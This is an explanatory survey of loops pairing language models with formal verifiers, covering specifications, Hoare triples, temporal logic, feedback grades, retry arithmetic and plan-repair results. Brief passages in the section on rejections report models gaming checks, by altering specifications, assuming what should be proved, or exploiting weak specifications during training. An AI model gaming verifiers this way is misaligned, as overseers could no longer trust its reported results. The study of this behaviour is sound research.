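# Language models and formal verifiers for revising agents' task specifications and programs

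## What a formal verifier checks and what a language model contributes

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Current models also write computer programs, plans for robots and software agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal), and specifications, which are formal statements of what a plan or program must achieve or avoid. A formal verifier, an older kind of program, takes a plan or program together with a specification and determines by proof or exhaustive check whether the specification holds. Since 2022 researchers have joined the two in a loop in which the language model makes a proposal, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model revises what was rejected.

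A verifier's accept-or-reject answer is called the verdict. Most verifiers also return diagnostics, a report of which conditions failed and where. The diagnostics often include a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of states on which the plan or program violates the specification. A verifier is sound if it never accepts something that violates the specification. A sound verifier may still reject a correct program because it ran out of time or failed to find a proof.

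### Intention, specification, artefact and environment model

Four things are easy to run together here, and a small example separates them. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the task of crossing a road at a traffic light. The *intention* is what a person means by that task, which is presumably to reach the other side unhurt and fairly soon. No verifier has access to it. The *specification* was a formula:

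traffic light ∧ □◇(green ∧ ¬car coming) → ◇goal

In words: if there is a traffic light, and there will always be another moment when it is green and no car is coming, then the agent eventually reaches the goal. The *artefact*, meaning the thing under test, was a controller that the researchers' algorithm built from GPT-3's written instructions. This controller was a finite state automaton, a small set of internal states with rules that pick the next action and the next state from what the agent currently observes. The *environment model* was a separate automaton that describes how the street responds to each action. (It has nothing to do with the language model; the two fields happen to share a word.)

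The environment model, not the formula, represents the danger of an accident. In the model, stepping out on red leads to a state with no exit, so an agent that does this never reaches the goal. The input file that Yang and colleagues print for their verifier also lists the assumptions that cars do not come in an endless stream, that every approaching car eventually passes, and that no car enters the crossing while the pedestrian light is green. The verifier ignores any run that breaks these assumptions, so its verdict does not cover a driver who goes through a red light.

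*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, states this dependence as a theorem. If the environment model contains every transition that the real system allows, then a controller that satisfies the specification in the model also satisfies it in the real system. This holds because any run of the real system that violated the specification would also be a run of the model, so the check on the model would have failed. If the model leaves out a transition, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also assumes that every action succeeds, for example that a car stops when it brakes.

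Ordinary programs rarely come with a separate environment model. The rules of the programming language and any assumptions the program may make about its inputs take its place.

### Contracts and temporal formulas

Specifications for programs usually take the form of a contract. A contract has a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program allows, and a postcondition Q, which must hold when the program returns. The standard notation is the Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

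{P} C {Q}

The triple {P} C {Q} holds if, whenever C starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. For example, {x > 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} holds when x is an integer. It fails with the weaker precondition x ≥ 0, because starting at x = 0 gives x = −1.

Under this reading, the triple expresses only partial correctness, so a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. Total correctness also requires that C finishes. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks total correctness by default, according to the University of Porto's *Verifying programs with Dafny*.

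A contract relates the start of a computation to its end, which suits a sorting routine but not a traffic controller that never stops. For requirements over time, researchers use temporal logic. Its formulas describe an infinite sequence of states, and two operators do most of the work:

- □φ, "always φ", holds at a moment if φ holds then and at every later moment.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", holds at a moment if φ holds then or at some later moment.

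The operators can be combined as □◇φ, which means that φ holds infinitely often. The road-crossing formula uses this combination to describe a light that repeatedly allows crossing, without end.

The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues has fifteen traffic rules in this notation. One is □(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right), which a single bad turn breaks. Another is □(pedestrian → ◇stop). No finite stretch of driving can break this rule, since the car might still stop later, so a counterexample has to be an endless run in which a pedestrian appears and the car never stops afterward. This also makes the rule weaker than it looks, because a car that passes the pedestrian and stops an hour later satisfies it.

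### Four kinds of verifier

| Kind | Examples | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checker | NuSMV | Controller, environment model, temporal formula | Accept, or a sequence of states that violates the formula |
| Deductive verifier | Dafny, Verus, Nagini | Program with its contract and proof annotations | Accept, or the conditions left unproved and their locations |
| Plan validator | VAL | Available actions, starting state and goal, plan | Valid, or invalid with advice on repair |
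| Proof assistant | Lean | Theorem and a proof of it | Accept, or the step that fails |

A model checker such as NuSMV combines the controller with the environment model into one larger automaton, in which each state pairs an environment state with a controller state. It then checks whether every possible run of this automaton satisfies the formula. In the 2023 work by Yang and colleagues, a language model produced a controller for turning right at a traffic light. The controller looked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, then turned. NuSMV returned a counterexample three states long, in which the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left just after the controller looks for pedestrians. The controller does not look left again and turns into the car's path.

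Exhaustive checking takes more computation as the number of cases grows. The driving example used ten yes-or-no facts about the scene, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations before counting the controller's own states, and each additional fact doubles the number.

Deductive verifiers check a program without enumerating its states. They turn the program and its contract into proof obligations, which are logical conditions that must all hold, and pass these to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver determines whether a formula about integers, arrays and the like can be true. An obligation holds if its negation cannot be true. Examples of deductive verifiers are Dafny, which has its own language, Verus, which works on Rust programs, and Nagini, which works on Python programs.

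Plan validators check plans written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies the conditions that must hold before each action and the effects that follow it. A validator steps through the plan from the starting state, checking that each action's conditions hold and that the goal is met at the end. VAL, the most widely used validator, also offers advice on repairing an invalid plan, according to course slides from the University of Toronto.

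In Lean, the user or a language model builds the proof with commands called tactics, and a small core program checks it. In a deductive verifier, a solver does most of the proof search.

Every verifier is a program and can have faults. For instance, performance optimisations in VAL's C++ code make it hard to tell whether the tool implements the meaning of PDDL exactly. A tool's designers aim for soundness, but users partly take it on trust. Lean's small core is meant to limit the amount of code that users have to trust.

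### A verified program, line by line

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study training language models against verifiers. They illustrate the parts of a verified program with a short Dafny method, `Find`, which takes an array of integers `a` and an integer `x` and returns an integer `i`. The keyword `ensures` marks a postcondition.

| Line | Part | Meaning |
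|---|---|---|
| `ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length` | Specification | `i` is a position in the array or one past the end |
| `ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x` | Specification | If `i` is a position, `x` is there |
| `ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x` | Specification | No earlier position holds `x` |
| `i := 0;` | Implementation | Start at the first position |
| `while i < a.Length` | Implementation | Go on until the end |
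| `invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length` | Proof annotation | `i` stays within bounds |
| `invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x` | Proof annotation | Nothing passed so far equals `x` |
| `if a[i] == x { return; }` | Implementation | Stop if `x` is here |
| `i := i + 1;` | Implementation | Otherwise move on |

The method has no precondition, so it must work for every array and every integer. Together, the three postconditions allow exactly one correct value of `i` for each input, which is the first position of `x` in the array, or the array's length if `x` does not occur.

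The two annotation lines do nothing when the program runs. They are there because a verifier cannot follow a loop through an unlimited number of rounds. After the loop, Dafny relies only on the loop invariants, the conditions that hold before and after each round, and on the fact that the loop has ended. The proof then breaks up into small steps:

1. On entry `i` is 0, so it is within bounds, and there are no earlier positions to worry about. Both invariants hold.
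2. Inside the loop `i` is below the array's length, so reading `a[i]` is safe.
3. If `a[i]` equals `x`, the method returns. That test gives the second postcondition, and the invariants give the other two.
4. If `a[i]` differs from `x`, then after `i` goes up by one it is still true that nothing passed so far equals `x`. Both invariants survive the round.
5. If the loop runs to the end, `i` equals the array's length. The second postcondition then has nothing to require, and the second invariant gives the third.
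6. The distance from `i` to the end shrinks in each round and cannot fall below zero, so the loop finishes.

The user never asked for steps 2 and 6. According to its guide, Dafny also proves that code terminates and has no run-time errors, such as an index out of bounds or a division by zero. Ma and colleagues sort all such obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions where one method calls another, safety, loop invariants and termination. Find involves only four of them because it calls no other method.

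When the verifier accepts the method, it has proved that for an array of any length and any `x`, the method finishes without error and returns the first position of `x` or the length of the array. No set of tests could establish that, since tests only sample the inputs. The proof does not show that the caller wanted the first position or that the method is fast enough.

If we delete the second invariant, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is still correct, because nothing links the earlier positions to `x` at the end of the loop. If we instead delete the third postcondition, Dafny will accept a method that never finds anything because it returns `a.Length` at once without looking at the array. That method still meets the two remaining postconditions.

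A three-line specification is easy to check by eye for such a gap, but real ones are longer. Ma and colleagues report a median of 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which they built from reported issues in widely used Python projects.

### Why researchers pair the two

Verifiers have existed for decades, but most programmers have never used one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*, attribute this to heavy computation and the expertise the tools require. Someone has to write the specification and proof annotations in a strict formal language. Language models, by contrast, accept requests in ordinary language and quickly produce a plausible draft, but they are trained to produce likely text, which may be false.

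Models have become much better at this kind of work. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, wrote code and proofs that together passed the verifier on 97.6% of the held-out DafnyBench tasks. A verifier is still needed to identify the failures, about one task in forty.

The reason to pair a language model with a formal verifier is that plans are generally easier to check than to find. If a plan has twelve steps and four possible actions at each, there are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, candidate plans, but checking any one of them takes only twelve steps. Good planning programs avoid most of that search, but finding a plan still generally takes more work than checking one. A language model can propose a plan without searching. The proposal needs no justification or track record behind it, because a sound verifier will reject a wrong plan whatever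 its source. Users therefore have to trust the verifier, the specification and, if there is one, the environment model, but not the proposal itself.

The asymmetry between proposing and checking is weaker for programs and controllers than for plans. A program or controller may have more states than a model checker can handle, and a deductive verifier needs annotations that can be harder to write than the code. In those cases, the language model has to supply both the proposal and much of the argument for it.

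### From sketches to prompts

The loop is older than language models. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced a system in which a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and a separate specification, and a synthesizer fills in the gaps. The system's underlying procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

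Suppose the sketch is x · h, where the constant h is unknown, and the specification requires the result to equal x + x for every x. Trying all values of x is impossible, so the procedure splits the problem between a learner and a verifier. The learner looks for an h that works on a short list of inputs. If the list contains only x = 0, any h works, so the learner might pick 7. The verifier then looks for an input on which 7x differs from x + x, and returns x = 1. That input joins the list, the learner now has to choose h = 2, and the verifier finds no further counterexample. In general, the task is to find an h such that φ(x, h) holds for all x, where φ is the specification. The procedure alternates between two easier problems, finding an h that satisfies φ on the inputs collected so far and checking whether that h fails on any x.

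In the original method, the learner was also a solver. In 2022, Yang and colleagues built GLM2FSA, an early version in which a language model generates the proposals. The algorithm prompts the language model for numbered instructions and turns each step into a state of an automaton, using words such as "if" and "wait" to determine the transitions. In the road-crossing example, NuSMV rejected two controllers before it accepted a third. The first stayed at the starting point forever because the environment model required the action "approach pedestrian crossing" and the instructions lacked it. This was more a mismatch with the environment model than a hazard. The second waited for green and then for the cars to clear, so the light could be red again by the time it crossed. Yang and colleagues remark that a human could easily have missed this.

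In that example a person read each counterexample and reworded the prompt. The check itself also relied on the language model. The algorithm asked GPT-3 whether differently worded actions, such as "cross the road" and "walk across the road", have the same effect, and merged them if it answered yes. If that answer was wrong, NuSMV would be checking something other than the instructions.

*Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) proposed sending the verifier's findings straight back to the language model. A follow-up by largely the same group, *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023), explicitly made the language model the learner and the SMT solver Z3 the verifier. One of its problems has six blocks on a table, some of them stacked, and a robot hand that moves one block at a time.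 The language model's twelve-step plan went wrong at step five, where the hand picks up block 2 from the table although block 2 is on block 3. Z3 identified the first five steps as the infeasible part, and the next prompt included the statement that any plan beginning with them is incorrect, which excluded many plans at once. The language model's next plan unstacked block 2 first, and Z3 accepted it.

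The language model in this system also translated the rules of the blocks world from English into the logical constraints that Z3 used. An error in that translation could make Z3 accept a plan that is physically impossible.

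## How the loop of proposal, verdict and revision works

In the blocks-world example, one rejection from Z3 was enough to produce a valid plan. Most loops run longer and need rules for what the language model sees after a rejection and when to give up. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes these rules out for Dafny programs. For a task x and a limit of K = 4 attempts, the loop runs as follows:

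1. **State.** The first prompt, s₁, contains the task x, which is a Dafny file with a specification and gaps to fill.
2. **Proposal.** The language model reads the current prompt sₜ and produces a proposal aₜ for the gaps.
3. **Check.** Ordinary code inserts aₜ into the file and runs Dafny on the completed program yₜ.
4. **Stopping rule.** If Dafny accepts yₜ, the loop returns it. If t = K, the loop ends with nothing.
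5. **Feedback.** Otherwise the code collects Dafny's diagnostics, eₜ.
6. **Next prompt.** A template Φ combines the task, the failed program and the diagnostics into sₜ₊₁ = Φ(x, yₜ, eₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

The model stays the same during the loop. Its proposals change only because the prompt changes and because a language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

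The model also does not decide whether its proposal passes. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) use ordinary code for everything except step 2. They argue that a model would have less capacity for the task if it also had to count its attempts and judge its own success, though they did not test this.

The acceptance rule is the full test a proposal must pass, and it can be stricter than the verifier's verdict. Tan's code, for example, also penalises any proposal that alters the specification or tells Dafny to assume what it should prove.

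Loops differ in how many past failures they keep. Tan's template keeps only the latest failure, while other systems add each failure to a growing record. In counterexample-guided synthesis with a solver as the learner, the solver must satisfy every recorded example, so it cannot repeat a refuted proposal, whereas a language model given the same record can still do so.

### Three grades of feedback

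The program x := x − 1 with precondition x ≥ 0 and postcondition x ≥ 0 is wrong, and a verifier could report this in more or less detail:

| Grade | Report |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Rejected |
| Located diagnostics | The postcondition x ≥ 0 may not hold on return |
| Counterexample | If x = 0 at the start, the program returns x = −1 |

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared these grades of feedback with the model and prompt held fixed. The model answered questions about which actions a set of software requirements makes mandatory in a given scenario. To check an answer, a solver looked for a case in which the requirements and the scenario held but the answer did not. With no feedback, the model's final answers were correct on 55.4% of questions. A bare rejection raised this only to 58.5%. Naming the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and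 adding the counterexample raised it to 98.5%. The gain from adding the counterexample may be smaller on other tasks, since a counterexample to a short answer can nearly reveal the correct one.

Ray and Goyal ran a similar comparison in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, the game executed it, and the model had four calls in total to win. In one game it proposed "go east, open chest, take spork", which failed because the chest was already open. The researchers varied what the model learned after such a failure and counted wins in 50 games:

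| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the failure and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus commands the game would accept, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus commands the game would accept, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of acceptable commands. Stating the location added little, perhaps because the error message already gave the number of the failing command. Extra calls did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games with the plain error message, Qwen won four and Llama won two, whether the limit was four calls or eight.

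A game can list the legal moves at any point, up to twelve of them in this experiment. A program verifier can usually return at most a counterexample, because it cannot list the correct programs.

The loop can give feedback only when its check detects a fault. In a side experiment on 15 Python tasks, Ray and Goyal gave the loop only one test per task. Every first answer from Qwen passed that test, so the loop gave no feedback, even though one answer failed the full test suite.

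### Counterexamples for patterns and for programs

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) studied counterexamples in a setting where a computer can always produce one for a wrong guess. The task is to find a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from examples of strings that do and do not match. After each guess, a checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the guess and the target disagree. Any string the automaton accepts is a counterexample, and if it accepts none, the guess is correct.

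A loop in the pattern can generate infinitely many counterexample strings, so the checker groups them. For example, the single counterexample S[0-9]#run covers the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run. The model often proposed patterns that contradicted examples already in its prompt, so the researchers added an inner loop that sends a pattern back for repair if it has a syntax error or mislabels any earlier counterexample.

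Success rose from 3.2% to 38.1% on the hardest group of tasks in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% on the hardest group in another. The baseline was ordinary prompting without counterexamples, so these gains reflect the whole method, including the inner loop and an instruction to prefer simple patterns. The checker also had access to the right answer, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. Liu and colleagues note that a checker could instead use known properties of the target, but it would then find only violations of those properties.

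Counterexamples are harder to obtain for programs. *ExVerus* (2026), which repairs proofs for the Rust verifier Verus, attributes this partly to the verifier translating source code into low-level conditions, which loses the constructs the programmer wrote. The ordinary error messages are often too coarse to show why a proof failed. More fundamentally, when a correct program fails verification only because its loop invariant is too weak, no input makes the program go wrong, so the fault to explain is in the proof.

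*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by checking the model's reasoning. In one example, a loop runs m times, with j counting up from 1. A variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by one in each round. The verifier has to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end.

GPT-4o proposed the invariants −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. All three are true, but they are not sufficient. When the loop ends, j is greater than m, and the invariants do not limit how much greater. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first one with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is the property to be proved. This does not work as an invariant because a loop iteration that starts with a = m could end with a = m + 1.

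The tool LORIS prompts the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed. A language model in a separate session translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver checks the implications one by one. In the example, the solver refuted the step from j > m to j = m + 1. After the model was given the incorrect step, it added the missing invariant j ≤ m + 1, and the verification succeeded.

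With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs. Two earlier tools that give the model counterexamples, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409. LORIS used about 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per success, while LaM4Inv used roughly 5,100 and Clause2Inv roughly 2,800. The tools differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the feedback alone. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Clause2Inv succeeded in 82.6% of its runs and LORIS in 81.9%.

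The translation step in LORIS is unreliable. Li and colleagues manually checked 108 translated steps and judged 90 (83.3%) correct. An error here is less serious than in the blocks-world system, where a bad translation could make Z3 accept an impossible plan. Frama-C, a separate verifier for C programs, checks LORIS's final invariants against the actual code, so a mistranslation can produce a misleading hint but cannot get a wrong invariant accepted.

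Even when the hint was right, the model sometimes responded to a failed invariant by weakening or deleting it, when the proof required a stronger one.

### Checking unfinished programs

All of these loops check a complete proposal. Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, an early system built on a 2023 open model, ran the verifier on unfinished programs. It adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores many lines of play and spends most effort on the promising ones. Each node of the tree is the beginning of a program, and each branch extends it. The search repeats four steps:

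1. Select a node by its score.
2. Let the language model extend the program until the verifier can judge it.
3. If the verifier rejects the extension, discard it and record −1. If the verifier accepts it, record +1 and add it to the tree, or return it if the program is complete.
4. Pass the result up to the earlier nodes on the same path.

A node's score is the average of its recorded results plus an exploration bonus:

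score = (average result) + p · c · √(ln N_parent / N)

Here N and N_parent count the visits to the node and to its parent, and p and c are constants. The bonus is large for nodes that the search has rarely visited, so a few bad results do not rule a branch out. At every node, the search can also request another alternative from the model, which lets it back out of a dead end.

The line `datatype Expr =` alone scores 0, which means the verifier cannot judge it yet. Adding `| Const(val: int)` raises the score to +1. In another example, a function has a wrong clause near its top, but the verifier can only reject it once the whole function is written, so the model continues for several lines after the mistake.

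The method assumes that if the verifier rejects a partial program, no continuation can make it correct, so a result of −1 is final. A result of +1 means only that nothing has failed so far, and there may still be no correct way to complete the program. The paper calls the verifier's result an upper bound on the node's true value.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the search on nine problems in Dafny and six in the proof assistant Coq. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of sampling whole programs until one passed. The weakest of the four methods was Reflexion, which, unlike the search, shows the model the verifier's error messages. This is compatible with the finding that richer feedback helps, because a model benefits from an error message only if it can use it. The researchers suggest that their model may have been poor at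 handling errors in rarely used languages.

### The arithmetic of retries

Simply sampling again is the baseline that any form of feedback has to beat. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 10% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a 20% chance of being solved on each attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the feasible half and none of the rest. That is 45% overall, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

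In this example, each failure also makes success on the next attempt less likely, because it is evidence that the task is one of the impossible ones. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success, but after ten failures the eleventh has only a 1.9% chance. A low success rate after failure is therefore expected even if the model does nothing wrong when it retries.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula, which averages (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks, where p is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds and k is the number of attempts. For a given average p, any variation in p between tasks lowers the overall chance of success when k is greater than 1. If enough tasks have a p close to zero, the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/k^α, where α depends on how many such tasks there are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving this share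 then requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts.

If p, the chance that one attempt solves a given task, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the expected unsolved share after k independent attempts is 1/(k + 1). That share falls to 10% after 9 attempts, 5% after 19 and 1% after 99. If p were 50% for every task, 7 attempts would bring it below 1%.

Retries also give wrong proposals more chances to slip through. If the specification is too weak, even a sound verifier will accept some programs that do not do what was wanted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has a formula for a checker that accepts wrong proposals with probability f. If the checker accepts every correct proposal, the chance that one attempt produces something acceptable is s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance that the loop returns a correct result within N attempts is

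[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ] · p/s

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct (p) and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong attempts (f), ten attempts give a correct result 61% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 11% of the time. As the number of attempts (N) grows, the share of correct results levels off at 85%, and the other 15% are wrong. Better specifications can raise that limit.

### The 4/δ bound

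In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) propose a formula for the average number of attempts a loop needs. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and completing the proof with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the program repeats the stage until it succeeds. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts when δ = 0.5 and 40 when δ = 0.1.

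The derivation is correct under these assumptions:

- δ is above zero and is the same for every task, stage and attempt.
- A retry is no more and no less likely to succeed than the attempt before it, so feedback makes no difference.
- The program never returns to an earlier stage, for example when a failed proof reveals a bug in the code.

The mixed tasks from the previous section violate the first assumption. If δ is 0.2 for half the tasks and zero for the rest, the average δ is 0.1 and the formula gives 40 attempts. The true figure is 20 for the feasible tasks, and the others never finish. The formula also gives 40 when δ is 0.19 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half, but the true average is about 210. This matters because the values of δ that Dantas and colleagues take from earlier work, between 0.36 and 0.88, are average success rates over many tasks.

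Even where the assumptions hold, 4/δ is the average number of attempts, so a run can take longer. With δ = 0.5, only 64% of runs finish within the expected eight attempts. The paper also gives a bound on the chance of a long run, meant for setting timeouts, but the bound is wrong. For δ = 0.5, it limits the chance of needing more than eight attempts to about 3%, but the chance under the paper's own model is 36%. The error comes from treating four consecutive stages as one.

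The researchers report that more than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula. Each trial drew four random waiting times from the mathematical model and added them up. The trials confirm the arithmetic, but they used no language model or verifier.

### Repair compared with a fresh start

Many studies report that a model does better with verifier feedback than on its first attempt. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), for example, models had to prove claims about program equivalence, and the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% on the first response to 79.7% with feedback. Some failures were easier to repair than others. Of 159 proofs that reached the right conclusion but contained a rejected step, 125 led to an accepted proof.

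The success rate of one of the models, Opus, rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, but repeated attempts alone could explain most of that gain. If all the tasks were equally hard, at least one of four independent attempts with a 54.5% success rate would succeed 96% of the time. To show that the feedback helped, an experiment has to compare it with the same number of fresh attempts.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, made that comparison for proofs in Lean. They took difficult problems from MiniF2F, a collection of formalised mathematics problems, along with one failed proof of each. Two fairly small models then had four attempts per problem, and the prompt varied in what it revealed about the failure. The table gives the number of problems solved:

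| The prompt contained | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The same, plus the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same notice, plus the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same notice, plus the failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

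Including the failed proof in the prompt did the most harm. Qwen reproduced it in 17% of its new attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. A failed proof of a different theorem did little harm, so the length of the prompt alone does not explain the effect.

For Qwen, the error message recovered nearly all of this loss, mostly on proofs in outdated Lean 3 syntax. The error message did not help DeepSeek-Prover. Neither model did reliably better with any kind of feedback than with the bare instruction.

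Showing a model its earlier proofs and their errors did not help in longer runs either. On 11 problems per model, with up to 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with this history and 62.8% when it started fresh each time. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with the history and 75.3% without it, a difference too large to be due to chance. Prompts with the history were also much longer, averaging over 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh start.

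These results may not carry over to the strongest current models, because Li and Li tested models of 27 and 7 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. The results show that an error message can help a model repair a proof it is shown, but that the model may still do better without seeing that proof.

### What happens after a rejection

Tan's thesis shows what one model did after its proposals failed. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in the four-attempt Dafny loop by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. A program that passed on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced this by a quarter, to 0.42 on the fourth. Over the course of training, success within four attempts on held-out tasks rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (Tan had first removed tasks with weak specifications, because an earlier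 model had learned to exploit them.)

Few of the verified programs came from repairing a failed attempt. Of 800 logged training runs, 256 ended in a verified program, 242 of them on the first attempt and only 14 after a failure. Of the 558 runs that began with a failure, 293 (52.5%) later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. Held-out tasks showed the same pattern, with 87 first-attempt successes and 3 repairs.

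In one collapsed run, the model's first program contained a sensible loop, but Dafny could not prove that the loop's invariant held at the start. The model could have strengthened the invariant or changed the starting values, but it submitted blanks for the remaining three attempts.

One of the rare repairs was to a program that finds the largest element of an array. Its invariant was too weak to prove the postcondition. On the fourth attempt, the model split the requirement into two parts: the value occurs in the array, and no element exceeds it. Dafny then accepted the program.

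The low repair rate must be partly due to selection, since tasks that fail on the first attempt are harder on average. If every attempt at every task had a 30% chance of success, three more attempts would have rescued about 370 of the 558 runs instead of 14. The counts do not show how much of that gap is due to harder tasks. Selection does not explain the blank edits, but the reward may have contributed to them, because it favoured getting the program right the first time and gave the model little practice at successful repair. Tan concludes that the model became better at writing Dafny before it became reliable at repairing it.

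Agents that act step by step also struggle after a rejection. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders. Before each action, a verifier checked the agent's proposal against the company's rules and sent it back for revision if it broke one. The verifier was a language model, so its verdicts carried no formal guarantee. After the verifier intervened, the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The checks and the extra planning around them multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

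These agents completed 21.3% of the episodes that had no rejections or errors, and 18.7% of those in which the verifier rejected at least one action but no other error occurred. The low completion rate after a rejection is therefore due more to the agents' general weakness than to the rejection itself.

The agents had up to three tries at each action. In over 95% of cases, they proposed something the verifier allowed after a single rejection. In the 28 episodes where an agent used up all three tries, the verifier returned the same reason for rejection each time. Sah and colleagues conclude that raising the limit to five or ten tries would have made almost no difference.

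## Revising plans and controllers

A plan is the simplest kind of proposal to revise in a loop because the available actions and the goal are already specified, so only the plan changes between attempts. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known design for this case in *Position*. They argued that a language model can neither plan reliably nor check its own plans, but that it is a good source of guesses for other software to test.

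### The LLM-Modulo design

In the LLM-Modulo design, named after satisfiability modulo theories, a large language model (LLM) writes a candidate plan and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, and can be tools such as VAL or a few lines of code that check that a trip stays within its budget. Soft critics assess style or the user's preferences, and may be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a "meta controller" merges the critics' feedback into one prompt for the next attempt. It may pass the feedback on as it is, summarise it, or change the prompt so that the model tries a different kind of plan.

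VAL needs a description of the actions to check a plan. A domain expert prepares this description once per domain, usually by correcting a language model's draft, and the end user fills in any missing parts of the goal once per problem. People take no part in the rounds of revision, because Kambhampati and colleagues think that would be too much work for them. The researchers also worry about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Similarly, someone who keeps rewording the prompt until the plan comes out right may be supplying the answer.

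Any plan the system returns has passed the hard critics' checks, but the system returns one only if the language model produces a valid plan before the rounds run out. In early tests with VAL as the critic and a limit of 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocks World, which has the same puzzles as Blocks World but disguises the names of actions and objects.

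Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design more fully on four scheduling benchmarks, with a limit of ten rounds. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
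| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

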